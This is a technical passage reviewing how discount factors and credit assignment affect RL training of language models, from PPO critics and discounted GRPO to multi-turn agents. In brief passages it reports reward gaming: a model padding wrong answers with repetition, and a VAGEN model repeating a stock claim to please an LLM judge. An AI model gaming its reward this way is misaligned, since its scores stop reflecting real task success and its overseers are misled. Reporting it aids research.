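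Yuan and colleagues found that ordinary PPO failed on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which need a long chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer). Soon after training began, replies became much shorter and accuracy fell. The researchers traced the failure to two faults in the critic.

One problem was how the critic was initialised. Developers often start it as a copy of the reward model, which has learned to score finished replies and tends to give lower scores to less complete text. The critic's predictions therefore rise as the reply goes on, and each rise counts as a positive error. The earliest tokens have the most such errors ahead of them, so they get the highest advantages, and the model's replies become shorter. The remedy was to train the critic on replies from a fixed policy before starting PPO.

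The other fault was that λ = 0.95 also applied to the critic's training targets. The final reward reaches the target for token t with weight λ^(T−t), which is practically zero for most of a long reply. The critic can therefore learn the value of an early token only from its own predictions for slightly later ones, which may be wrong too. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the critic and kept 0.95 for the policy, where lower variance speeds up training. Both changes were needed to raise the AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0. *VAPO* (2025), a later training method, also sets λ separately for the critic and the policy.

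When λ is 0.95, GAE's advantage estimate relies on the critic's predictions for later tokens, so errors in those predictions bias the estimate. Yuan and colleagues argue that training the critic with a different λ from the policy's adds no bias to the policy's update, but this is true only of the prediction that GAE subtracts as a baseline.

Errors in the critic's predictions can be large. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied critics for maths problems with γ = λ = 1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The value of an unfinished reply is then the probability that it will end correctly. They estimated how this probability changed by sampling many continuations from fixed points in each reply, then checked whether the critic's prediction had moved in the same direction. It had done so 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance.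 In one reply, a false claim reduced the probability of success by 0.99 while the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

Their remedy depends on γ being 1, because only then is the value a probability that Bayes' rule can update:

new odds = old odds × P(token | success) / P(token | failure)

If the odds of success are 1 to 1 and the next token is three times as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds become 3 to 1 and the value rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The new critic therefore predicts the change in log-odds at each token and adds the changes up. With this critic, average maths scores rose by 7.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. In a controlled comparison, however, it predicted the direction of the change correctly 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. This improvement is small,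 so better tracking may not fully explain the higher scores.

### How many tokens a correct answer is worth

Suppose policy A answers 90% of questions correctly and always uses 500 tokens, while policy B answers 88% correctly and always uses 300. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Their values are 0.9γ⁵⁰⁰ and 0.88γ³⁰⁰, leaving out a factor of 1/γ that both share.

| γ per token | Policy A (90%, 500 tokens) | Policy B (88%, 300 tokens) | Better policy |
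|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.880 | A |
| 0.9999 | 0.856 | 0.854 | A |
| 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.652 | B |
| 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.043 | B |

The two policies have equal discounted value when γ²⁰⁰ = 0.88/0.9, which gives γ ≈ 0.99989. If B were right 89.9% of the time instead of 88%, they would be equal at γ ≈ 0.999994. The smaller the difference in accuracy, the closer γ has to be to 1 for the more accurate policy to have the higher discounted value.

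A developer can choose γ by deciding how much extra accuracy would justify an extra token. When γ is close to 1, each extra token must raise the number of correct answers by a proportion of about 1−γ to be worthwhile. An extra 100 tokens must therefore produce about 1% more correct answers at γ = 0.9999 and about 10% more at γ = 0.999. Although 0.999 looks like a very mild discount, few developers would accept the 10% requirement for a maths tutor.

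A wrong reply earns 0 at any length, so discounting gives the model no direct incentive to give up sooner on questions it cannot answer. Discounting also favours uneven reply lengths for a given average. Suppose policy C is as accurate as A but uses 100 tokens for half the questions and 900 for the other half. Both average 500 tokens, but at γ = 0.999 C is worth 0.590 and A 0.546. Uneven lengths are reasonable if the questions differ in difficulty, but a user who always gets the 900-token replies may still object.

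### Accuracy first, then length

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues prove that when γ is close enough to 1, discounting shortens replies without any loss of accuracy. Their theorem covers replies with a maximum length of H tokens and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability of a correct answer and L the average length of the correct replies. The discounted value of a policy is then

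J = p(1 − (1−γ)(L−1)) + a remainder

where the remainder is at most ½(H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)². As γ approaches 1, p dominates. If some other policy had a higher p, it would also have a higher J once γ was close enough to 1. A Blackwell-optimal policy, one that is optimal for every such γ, must therefore have the highest possible p. Among policies with the same p, the next term decides, so it must also have the smallest L.

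The proof that such a policy exists assumes a finite set of policies. A network's parameters can vary continuously, but if the deployed model always picks its most probable token, only finitely many policies are possible within the length limit.

The theorem shows that discounting would favour a shorter policy with the same accuracy if one existed, but not that one exists. Exact ties in accuracy are also rare for a trained network. Ayoub and colleagues give a sufficient bound on γ, but it is far too strict to use. Even with ten states, it guarantees the result only when 1−γ is below about 10⁻¹⁵⁰. In practice, they search for the lowest γ that keeps accuracy on the training problems as high as it was without a discount.

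The training score for a reply is

score = γᴷ × correctness + formatting

where K counts only the reasoning tokens, which the model writes between special tags. The formatting reward, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right tags, has no discount. When they discounted the whole reply instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell by 0.5% to 1.0%. The model sometimes left out the tags that the answer checker needed, or saved tokens by dropping zeros from long numbers.

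They had to guard against a worse failure too, in which the model learns to stop early and forgets how to reason. A penalty on drift from a recent copy of the model keeps each update small, but they replace that copy at intervals, so the model can still change a lot over the whole run. They also gave the discounted models more attempts per question where necessary, because shorter replies contain less text to learn from.

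Training used GRPO, which compares each reply's score with the average for its group and gives every token in the reply the same credit. The discount therefore makes long replies less attractive without making early tokens matter less than late ones. The discount also lets the model learn from easy questions. When all the replies in a group are correct, they would have equal scores without a discount and the model would learn nothing from them, but the discount makes the shorter replies score above average.

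The pressure to shorten replies can be stronger than γ suggests, because the original version of GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose a group has four correct replies with 100, 200, 300 and 400 reasoning tokens. At γ = 0.9999, their scores range only from 0.990 to 0.961, but after division the shortest has an advantage of about +1.3 and the longest about −1.3. At γ = 0.999, the advantages are nearly the same. In a group where half the replies are correct and half are wrong, the advantages without a discount would be +1 and −1. On easy questions, where every reply is correct, length can therefore count as much as correctness does in a mixed group. A γ very close to 1 does little to reduce this pressure, which is a good reason to check accuracy directly.

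The table shows some of the results. MATH, MINERVA, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench are harder problem sets than GSM8K. Qwen, Llama and Phi-4 are open models.

| Model and test | Accuracy, no discount | Accuracy, discount | Tokens, no discount | Tokens, discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
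| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, MINERVA | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4, OlympiadBench | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, OlympiadBench | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Replies became 13% to 43% shorter in every case, and accuracy usually stayed about the same. The clearest exception is Phi-4 on OlympiadBench, which lost 1.2 points of accuracy and saved 352 tokens. By the exchange rate above, that trade is worthwhile only to a developer whose γ is below about 0.9999.

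The large gains on AIME and AMC are less convincing than the GSM8K and MATH results, which average three training runs with ten evaluations each. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the increase from 14.0% to 19.3% amounts to fewer than two more correct answers. The researchers searched for a γ that kept training accuracy high, so the results show that a good γ often exists, but a developer with a different model would need to search again. When they varied γ for a small Qwen3 model, lower values reliably shortened the replies but could also reduce accuracy.

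Yang and colleagues describe more direct ways to control length: giving no reward to replies over a limit, penalising only the tokens beyond a threshold, or training the model to meet a target length given in the prompt. A threshold does not affect short replies, while a discount penalises the 50th token about as much as the 1,000th. They consider it an open question whether combining a discount with these methods would help.

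### Separate discounts for separate rewards

A reply can earn several kinds of reward, and they need not share a discount factor. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems with PPO. They found that after enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself, because wrong answers were penalised less when the reasoning was long. They added a penalty that applies to the repeated tokens themselves, whereas the correctness reward comes at the end of the reply.

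This difference in position is a reason to use different discounts. A repetition penalty with γ = 0.99 has less than 1% of its weight 500 tokens earlier, so it discourages the repetition without discouraging the reasoning that preceded it. Yeo and colleagues therefore changed the advantage estimate to give each kind of reward m its own discount:

Aₜ = Σₗ Σₘ γₘˡ rₘ,ₜ₊ₗ − V(sₜ)

λ is set to 1, so only the discount factor reduces the weight of distant rewards. The table gives accuracy for each combination on MATH-500, a sample of the MATH problems, and TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions.

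| Correctness γ | Repetition γ | MATH-500 | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4 | 20.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 25.7 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 26.0 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 24.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 18.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 15.6 |

The best combination has no discount on correctness and a slight one on repetition. Discounting both at 0.99 left the model worse than before reinforcement learning. The model also abandoned one approach after another when none led quickly to an answer, using the word "alternatively" more often as it did so. Yeo and colleagues suggest that only the tokens shortly before a correct answer got any reward, so training undervalued the intermediate steps. At γ = 0.99, a step 1,000 tokens before the end has a weight of about 0.00004.

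This seems to contradict Ayoub and colleagues, who discounted correctness with little or no loss. The most likely explanation is the missing factor γ^(t−1). Without it, Yeo and colleagues' formula gives an early token less credit than a late one, whereas Ayoub and colleagues shrink the score of the whole reply and then share it equally among the tokens. Yeo and colleagues' replies were probably also much longer, since their model had a window of about 16,000 tokens, and a γ that is safe for 200 tokens of reasoning can do severe damage over several thousand. Nobody has compared the two methods using the same model and γ, so this explanation is untested.

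The discount can also vary from token to token. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) sets it according to the model's uncertainty:

γₜ = exp(−αHₜ)

Here Hₜ is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the discount. The weight of token t is the product of the factors up to and including that token, so α = 0 gives ordinary GRPO. If α is 0.1 and Hₜ is 0.1 at every token, the 300th token has a weight of about 0.05. The weights fall from the start of the reply to the end, the opposite direction to the returns in PPO, so the final answer gets the least training after a long stretch of uncertain reasoning.

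### The objection from rewards at the end

Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fibration Policy Optimization* that language models effectively require γ = 1. A reply often can't be judged right or wrong until it is complete, so a discount shrinks the only signal that training depends on.

They acknowledge that γ = 1 also has a cost. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the method that PPO simplifies, guarantees that an update will not make the policy worse as long as the token probabilities change by no more than a certain amount. In their version of the analysis, that amount is

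(1−γ)/(8γ)

The change that the guarantee allows is about 0.0013 at γ = 0.99, 0.00013 at γ = 0.999 and zero at γ = 1. Li, Tsu and colleagues reject the workaround of starting training with a lower γ and raising it gradually towards 1, because the early stages would suppress the final reward and the size of the reward would keep changing. For a 1,000-token reply, raising γ from 0.999 to 0.9999 increases the discounted reward from 0.37 to 0.90, although the reply is no better. They recommend keeping γ at 1 and choosing the size of the updates by experiment, as people already do with PPO and GRPO.

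The objection rests on reasoning rather than on a test of gradually increasing γ. Its strength depends on the length of the reply. At γ = 0.9999, a 300-token reply keeps 97% of its reward and a 10,000-token reply keeps 37%. Yeo and colleagues' results support the objection where replies are long and early tokens get less credit, while Ayoub and colleagues' results are good evidence that a fixed, carefully chosen γ can work. A changing reward scale is also less of a problem for GRPO when it divides by the spread of each group's scores.

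### Applying this to human feedback

These experiments all used problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. The formulas for how credit fades also apply to RLHF, because they depend only on the reward coming at the end. A typical chat reply of a few hundred tokens is far longer than the roughly 20 tokens over which λ = 0.95 gives errors much weight. RLHF developers also often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, so they should expect the same bias towards short replies. The experiments don't measure how much this bias harms ordinary conversation.

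The theorem about accuracy and length carries over only in part, because a reward model's score can be negative. For a score r and a reply of τ tokens, the same expansion gives

J ≈ E[r] − (1−γ)E[(τ−1)r]

When γ is close enough to 1, the average score still takes priority, but the second term favours short replies only if their scores are positive. Suppose two replies with 100 and 300 tokens both score 1. At γ = 0.999 they are worth 0.91 and 0.74, so the shorter one is better. If the developer subtracts 2 from every score, they are worth −0.91 and −0.74, so the longer one is better. Human comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, so the same discount could lead one chatbot to give short replies and another to give long ones.

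Yeo and colleagues use this effect deliberately. Their reward penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, so that the model keeps reasoning when it is uncertain. In a chatbot, the same reward would encourage padding in the worst replies.

A developer could avoid negative scores by replacing every score with the predicted probability that the reply beats a fixed alternative. This changes the objective slightly, because improving a reply that is already almost certain to win barely raises its score. Multiplying the new score by 0.74 for a long reply makes the drift penalty about 35% stronger relative to the score, unless the developer reduces β to match.

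A maths checker accepts a correct answer even if it is short, but a student using a chatbot may need a longer explanation. For a chatbot that reasons before it replies, discounting only the reasoning tokens is therefore the most promising part of Ayoub and colleagues' method. The user has to wait for the reasoning but usually doesn't need to read it, and the visible reply can be as long as the raters think it should be.

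## Discounting rewards across turns

When several turns of a conversation each have a score, the developer has to decide how much credit an earlier turn should receive for later scores. The usual rule credits each turn with Gₜ, the return from that turn on, discounted by a factor γ per turn. In the simplest methods, every token of a reply receives the turn's full credit. Most tests of this rule use models that write code or operate software, because a computer can score those turns.

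### From scores to credits

Suppose three turns have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1.5. At γ = 0.4, the discounted return is 1.5 for the last turn, 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.4 for the second, and 0 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56 for the first.

| Turn | Score | Credit at γ = 0.4 | Credit at γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At γ = 0.4, the credits are in the same order as the scores. The model learns mainly from what each reply achieved, with a little extra credit for preparing the next one. At γ = 0.8, the failed first turn gets more credit than the best turn. This encourages first attempts that help later turns succeed, even if they fail themselves. It also encourages bad replies that the model happened to recover from, because the formula credits the first turn for later rewards whether or not it helped.

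The last turn is at a disadvantage regardless of its quality, because no later turns add to its credit. If four turns all score 1, their credits at γ = 0.8 are 2.95, 2.44, 1.8 and 1. Methods related to GRPO then subtract an average over all the turns. In the three-turn example that average is 1.7, so the best turn ends up with −0.2. This does not bias training, since any other reply on that turn would have had the same amount subtracted, but it adds noise. A critic that predicts the return for each turn separately would avoid most of this noise.

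### Refining a program over several turns

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to a 32-billion-parameter model that writes kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. On each turn, the model writes a kernel. A computer compiles, tests and times it, and the model reads the results before trying again. An incorrect kernel scores 0. A correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed as a multiple of PyTorch's, a standard machine-learning library. The scores above would therefore describe an incorrect kernel, a correct one that runs at half PyTorch's speed, and a correct one that runs 20% faster.

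They first considered two simpler rules. Crediting each turn with only its own score (γ = 0) gave early kernels no credit for leading to fast ones later. Crediting every turn with the best score of the whole attempt ignored what each turn had contributed. They then compared the discounted sum with a discounted maximum, in which a turn's credit is the largest of rₜ, γrₜ₊₁, γ²rₜ₊₂ and so on.

The two rules can disagree about which attempt is better, because the sum favours a run of decent kernels while the maximum favours a single excellent one. Suppose one attempt scores 0.8 on all three turns and another scores 0, 0 and 2. At γ = 0.8, the first turn of the steady attempt receives 1.95 under the sum but only 0.8 under the maximum. The first turn of the other attempt receives 1.28 under both.

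Taking a maximum also makes a critic harder to use. If this turn scores 1 and the best later score is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the maximum averages 1.5 without a discount. If a critic predicted only the average of the best later score, which is 1, the maximum calculated from its prediction would be 1. Kevin's training avoids this problem because it has no critic.

Baronio and colleagues trained models with both rules at γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8, and tested each on up to eight turns. The sum with γ = 0.4 did worse on the first turn but improved the most with more turns, and was best by the eighth. The maximum with γ = 0.8 did better when there were fewer turns. They chose the sum with γ = 0.4 for the final model, which they trained on attempts of four turns.

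The table compares it with a model they trained on single attempts. Each model made 16 attempts at each of 100 new tasks, with eight turns per attempt. A failed attempt counts as a speed of 0.

| | Multi-turn training | Single-turn training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a correct kernel in any attempt | 82% | 82% |
| Mean speed of the best attempt, relative to PyTorch | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Attempts with a correct kernel | 46% | 45% |
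| Mean speed over all attempts | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Multi-turn training made the kernels faster without making correct ones more common. The gain in speed is large for the best of 16 attempts and small for a typical one. With only one turn, the single-turn model was slightly better, as expected from its training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of assigning credit across turns, because only the multi-turn model practised reading test results during training. The results are decent evidence for training on several turns, but weak evidence for any particular γ.

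A discount of 0.4 gives an effective horizon of 1.7 turns and a weight of 0.0016 to a score seven turns later. Baronio and colleagues nevertheless judged the models by their fastest kernel in eight turns, without discounting, so their γ is part of the estimator. A short horizon may be enough here because each kernel gets its own score immediately and the next one builds on it. In the tutoring example the benefit comes later, and 0.4 is below the threshold of 2/3, so a tutor trained with this γ would give answers.

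### A test with at most three turns

In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) tested more values of γ. Their method, GTPO, trains a model to solve maths problems by writing code, reading the output and continuing. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1 on the last turn, and a turn with a formatting error loses 0.1. A wrong answer can earn up to 0.5 if its code resembles the code in correct attempts. The table shows accuracy on two sets of maths problems for a 7-billion-parameter model.

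| γ per turn | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.6% | 20.2% | 45.4% |
| 0.7 | 72.8% | 17.5% | 45.1% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 21.3% | 46.9% |
| 1 | 72.2% | 20.2% | 46.2% |

The table doesn't support Ding and colleagues' strong conclusion that γ = 0.9 is best and that the choice is crucial. The results for 0.9 and 1 differ by less than two questions on MATH-500 and by five correct answers out of 480 attempts on AIME. With at most three turns, γ = 0.9 still gives the first turn 81% of the final reward, so a large difference was unlikely.

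It is also unclear whether discounting causes that difference. The scores for γ = 1 are identical to those of another run with neither discounting nor partial credit for wrong answers, so the two may be the same run. When Ding and colleagues added only discounting to that run, the average fell from 46.2% to 45.3%. It rose to 46.9% when they also added partial credit.

### What an extra turn costs

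Discounting had a much larger effect on longer tasks. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which a model carries out requests such as moving a wake-up alarm and switching off the others. A task can take up to 50 turns. AppWorld uses a list of checks to test whether a task is complete, and Ma and colleagues ran these checks after every turn. The reward for each turn was half the change in the fraction of checks passed, and a completed task earned a further 1 at the end.

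Each turn's advantage is the sum of two terms. The first compares the attempt's total score with the scores of other attempts at the same task, and is the same for every turn. The second is the return from that turn onwards, minus the average return over all turns. Only the second term is discounted. Without discounting (γ = 1), the difference in credit between two neighbouring turns is the reward of the earlier one, so a turn that passes a new check gets more credit than the turn after it, while a turn that only looks something up gets the same credit as the turn after it.

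The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

Ma and colleagues explain the losses as a "length tax". Let D be the discounted value, seen from some earlier turn, of all the rewards still to come after a certain point. Adding a turn at that point which leaves the apps unchanged moves each of those rewards one turn further away, so D becomes γD. Every earlier turn loses

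(1 − γ)D

in credit. At γ = 0.95, each extra turn therefore costs the earlier turns 5% of the reward still to come, and ten extra turns cost them 40%. At γ = 1, the cost is zero.

Discounting reduces the reward by the same factor for each extra turn, whether the turn is pointless or prevents a mistake. Suppose that five turns of checking would raise the probability of success from 0.7 to 0.85. At γ = 0.95, the discounted value after checking is 0.85 × 0.95⁵ = 0.66, which is less than 0.7, so the model does better to skip the checking. Weighting the turns correctly in the gradient would not change this, because the shorter attempt has a higher value under the discounted objective itself.

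The training data are consistent with this explanation. At γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of the groups in which every attempt succeeded. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts at γ = 1, the share fell to between 5% and 16%. The trained models also used fewer turns.

| Model and difficulty of tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
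|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4 billion, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4 billion, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9 billion, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9 billion, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9 billion, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Most of the losses were on medium and hard tasks, where the missing turns were often necessary, but the larger model did worse even on easy tasks. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern with another method, GiGPO, when they gave it the same progress rewards. Raising GiGPO's γ from 0.95 to 1 made almost no difference for the smallest model, but increased the 35-billion-parameter model's success rate from 57.0% to 74.4%.

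*GEM* describes the lack of an incentive to finish sooner as a drawback of γ = 1. On AppWorld that incentive did more harm than good, because finishing sooner had no value in itself. If extra turns are undesirable in themselves, subtracting a fixed penalty per turn from the reward is more transparent than lowering γ. The penalty doesn't depend on how much reward lies ahead, and the developer can express it in the same units as success.

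A discount factor (γ) of 0.4 worked well in Kevin, while 0.95 did damage in ProCredit, but the two setups differed. Kevin had a fixed four turns in training and a full score on every turn, so it could not gain credit by stopping early. The AppWorld models chose when to stop, and most of their reward came at the end. At γ = 0.4, a reward 20 turns away would have a weight of about one in 100 million.

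### Separate discounts for turns and tokens

The methods described so far assign the same credit to every token in a reply. Two other methods estimate advantages for both turns and tokens, with a separate γ and GAE parameter λ for each level.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, train models that read images, such as a picture of a puzzle or a robot's surroundings. Their Bi-Level GAE starts with the turns:

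1. The critic predicts the return at the end of each reply. Call this prediction Vₜ.
2. The error for a turn is δₜ = rₜ + γ_turn Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ, with the next value set to 0 after the last turn.
3. Working backwards from the last turn, the advantage is Aₜ = δₜ + γ_turn λ_turn Aₜ₊₁.
4. Inside each reply, the error for a token is the change in the critic's prediction, with γ_token applied to the later prediction, minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model.
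5. The last token's advantage is its own error plus the turn's advantage Aₜ. Each earlier token's advantage is its own error plus γ_token λ_token times the advantage of the token after it.

Suppose a reply has three tokens, and the critic predicts 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 before the successive tokens and 0.7 after the last. The conversation then goes better than expected, and the turn's advantage is 0.2. With γ_token = λ_token = 1 and no drift penalty, the token errors are 0, 0.2 and 0.1. The last token's advantage is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the first two tokens each have an advantage of 0.5. If γ_token λ_token were 0.95, the first token of a 100-token reply would get less than 1% of the turn's advantage. Separate discounts therefore don't by themselves prevent credit from fading within a reply.

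The full method, which also rewards the model for accurately describing the current and next state, raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score across five kinds of task from 0.76 to 0.82. Wang and colleagues found Bi-Level GAE alone less reliable, with significant but inconsistent gains and unstable training where intermediate rewards were sparse or inaccurate. When they added it to a model that reasoned freely, success rose from 0.39 to 0.62 on one task but stayed at 0.43 on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

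VETTA, whose mixture of turn and token advantages came up earlier, computes the two separately:

1. The critic has two outputs. One predicts the return before each reply, and the other predicts it before each token.
2. For the turns, GAE uses γ = λ = 0.95.
3. For the tokens, it uses γ = λ = 1 and continues from the last token of one reply to the first token of the next, skipping any text the model did not write.
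4. Training then mixes the two as described earlier, with a constant α multiplying each token's deviation from the reply's average.

Separate turn and token outputs make sense because the two discounts imply different correct predictions at the same point. If a success worth 1 is certain but ten turns away, the turn output should predict 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 and the token output should predict 1. On WebShop, the simulated shop, Chen and colleagues found a success rate of 72.8% with two outputs and 65.0% with a single shared output.

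The choice of γ = λ = 1 for tokens has a less obvious consequence. A token's advantage is then the total reward from the current turn onwards, G, minus the critic's prediction before that token. G is the same for every token in the reply, so subtracting the average cancels it:

(G − Vⱼ) − (G − average of V) = average of V − Vⱼ

The outcome of the conversation therefore affects only the credit for the whole reply. The critic's predictions alone determine how that credit is divided among the tokens, and the *TPPO* experiments showed that these predictions can be no better than chance for long reasoning.

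Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the method on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Advantage used to train the model | What the critic learns to predict | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | Turns and tokens | 59.8% |
| Token | Turns and tokens | 67.4% |
| Turn plus token, average not subtracted | Turns and tokens | 55.0% |
| Turn plus token, average subtracted | Turns and tokens | 72.8% |
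| Turn | Turns only | 68.0% |
| Token | Tokens only | 44.8% |

Subtracting the average changed the score by 17.8 points. Without it, the token advantages also change the credit for the whole reply, so the final outcome counts twice. The comparison with turn-level credit alone is less impressive. The best turn-only version reached 68.0%, and the two turn-only versions differ by 8.2 points even though the model learns from the same kind of advantage in both. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA led the best alternative by only about one point on both WebShop and ALFWorld.

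A third comparison favours a single advantage per turn. In *ERA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan household tasks and control a robot arm in simulation. On types of task not seen in training, one advantage per turn gave success rates of 60% for planning and 43.8% for the arm, compared with 48% and 35.4% for token-level estimates. Bi-Level GAE did only modestly better than token-level estimates. Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest that it still depends on unstable predictions for individual tokens. VETTA limits this dependence by subtracting the average, which may be why it did better than turn-level credit while Bi-Level GAE did worse. However, none of these experiments compares all three methods under the same conditions.

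Together, the results are good evidence for assigning credit to whole turns and weaker evidence for adding token-level detail. A developer could reasonably start with one advantage per turn and add a centred token term only if it improves results across several training runs.

### The objective that training actually follows

As mentioned earlier, most training code omits a factor that belongs in the gradient of the discounted objective. If the first turn is t = 0, that gradient is

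∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

and the missing factor is γᵗ. In the three-turn example at γ = 0.8, the usual credits are 1.6, 2.0 and 1.5. With the missing factor they would be 1.6, 1.6 and 0.96, so the last turn would have much less influence. Without it, PPO and similar methods lose the guarantees of ordinary gradient methods, as *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) notes.

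According to *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, researchers have often mistaken the usual policy gradient update for the gradient of the discounted objective. Thomas showed in 2014 that it is not, but left open whether it was the gradient of some other objective. Nota and Thomas proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) that no such objective exists.

The usual update is not the gradient of any smooth function unless γ = 1, as a two-turn conversation shows. Suppose a tutor's first turn earns nothing but keeps the student talking with probability p. If the student continues, the tutor gives a useful reply with probability q, which earns 1. The discounted return is γpq, so its slope is γq with respect to p and γp with respect to q. The usual update drops the factor γ for the second turn, so it keeps γq but replaces γp with p. If these were both slopes of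 one smooth function, the first would change with q at the same rate as the second changes with p. Those rates are γ and 1, which are equal only when γ = 1.

In this example the update still raises both probabilities, as it should, but it can go wrong when the same parameters control different turns. Suppose a tutor cannot distinguish the first of two turns from the second, so it asks a question with the same probability on both. A question on the first turn raises the reward on the second by 1.5, and a question on the second turn lowers the reward on that turn by 1. Asking on both turns gains 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 without a discount and 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 at γ = 0.5, so always asking is best under both objectives. The usual update at γ = 0.5 instead computes 0.5 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.25. Training therefore makes questions rarer until the tutor never asks, which is the worst policy under either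 objective.

A language model that reads the whole transcript can tell the turns apart, so such an extreme failure is unlikely. But the model uses the same parameters to reply on every turn, so a milder version of the conflict is possible.

*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* treats the usual policy gradient update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted objective, on the grounds that the discounted objective rarely reflects what practitioners want. This is a sensible reading of Kevin and ProCredit, since both research teams evaluated their models without a discount.

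A developer who actually wants the discounted objective, for instance because users leave, can restore the factor γᵗ. Alternatively, the developer can end each simulated conversation with probability 1 − γ after every turn and use undiscounted returns, which makes the average update exactly equal to the discounted gradient.

### From tools to people

The formulas in this section apply to any sequence of turns, so the length tax and the missing factor also affect conversations. The best γ depends on the task, and these tasks differ from conversation in several ways.

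The source of the score matters most. A computer can test a kernel or rerun AppWorld's checks after each turn, but it has no such check for whether a student is closer to understanding algebra. A developer would need a reward model to score each turn or a learned forecast of later turns. Reward models also have no natural zero point, and if most replies have negative scores, discounting favors extra turns instead of penalizing them.

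Extra turns also burden human users. An app keeps responding through a thirtieth query, but some users would have left long before then, and a discount can represent those departures. The loss of accuracy on AppWorld therefore doesn't justify setting γ = 1 for every chatbot.

The tasks also allow repeated attempts from the same starting point. Kevin made 16 attempts at each task during training, and the group average requires several attempts. A developer can't return a real student to the same starting point and try a different explanation, so this kind of training would need simulated users.

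ToolSandbox, in which a model uses tools while talking to a simulated user, is the closest test to a conversation in these papers. Compared with GRPO, Ma and colleagues' method raised the success rate of their smallest model from 81.0% to 84.5%, and those of the other two by 2.4 and 3.6 points. The evaluation had only 21 tasks, and milestones in the software determined success. Every run used γ = 1, so the experiment supports turn-level credit but doesn't test discounting.

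More precise credit can also make a flawed score easier to exploit. In VAGEN, another language model judged the trained model's descriptions of the current and next state. On FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice to reach a gift, the trained model began to repeat that the player would be at the gift, regardless of the actual situation. Wang and colleagues found that this became more pronounced with Bi-Level GAE, which made training more sensitive to the judge's scores. A chatbot whose replies are each judged could similarly learn to repeat a stock phrase, such as telling every student that they are nearly there.

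## Estimating the effect of a reply on later turns

Developers can't take a real user back to the same point in a conversation and try a second reply, so they have to estimate the effect of a reply on later turns. They can estimate it from live conversations, logged ones, or ones in which a second language model plays the user.

| Source | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
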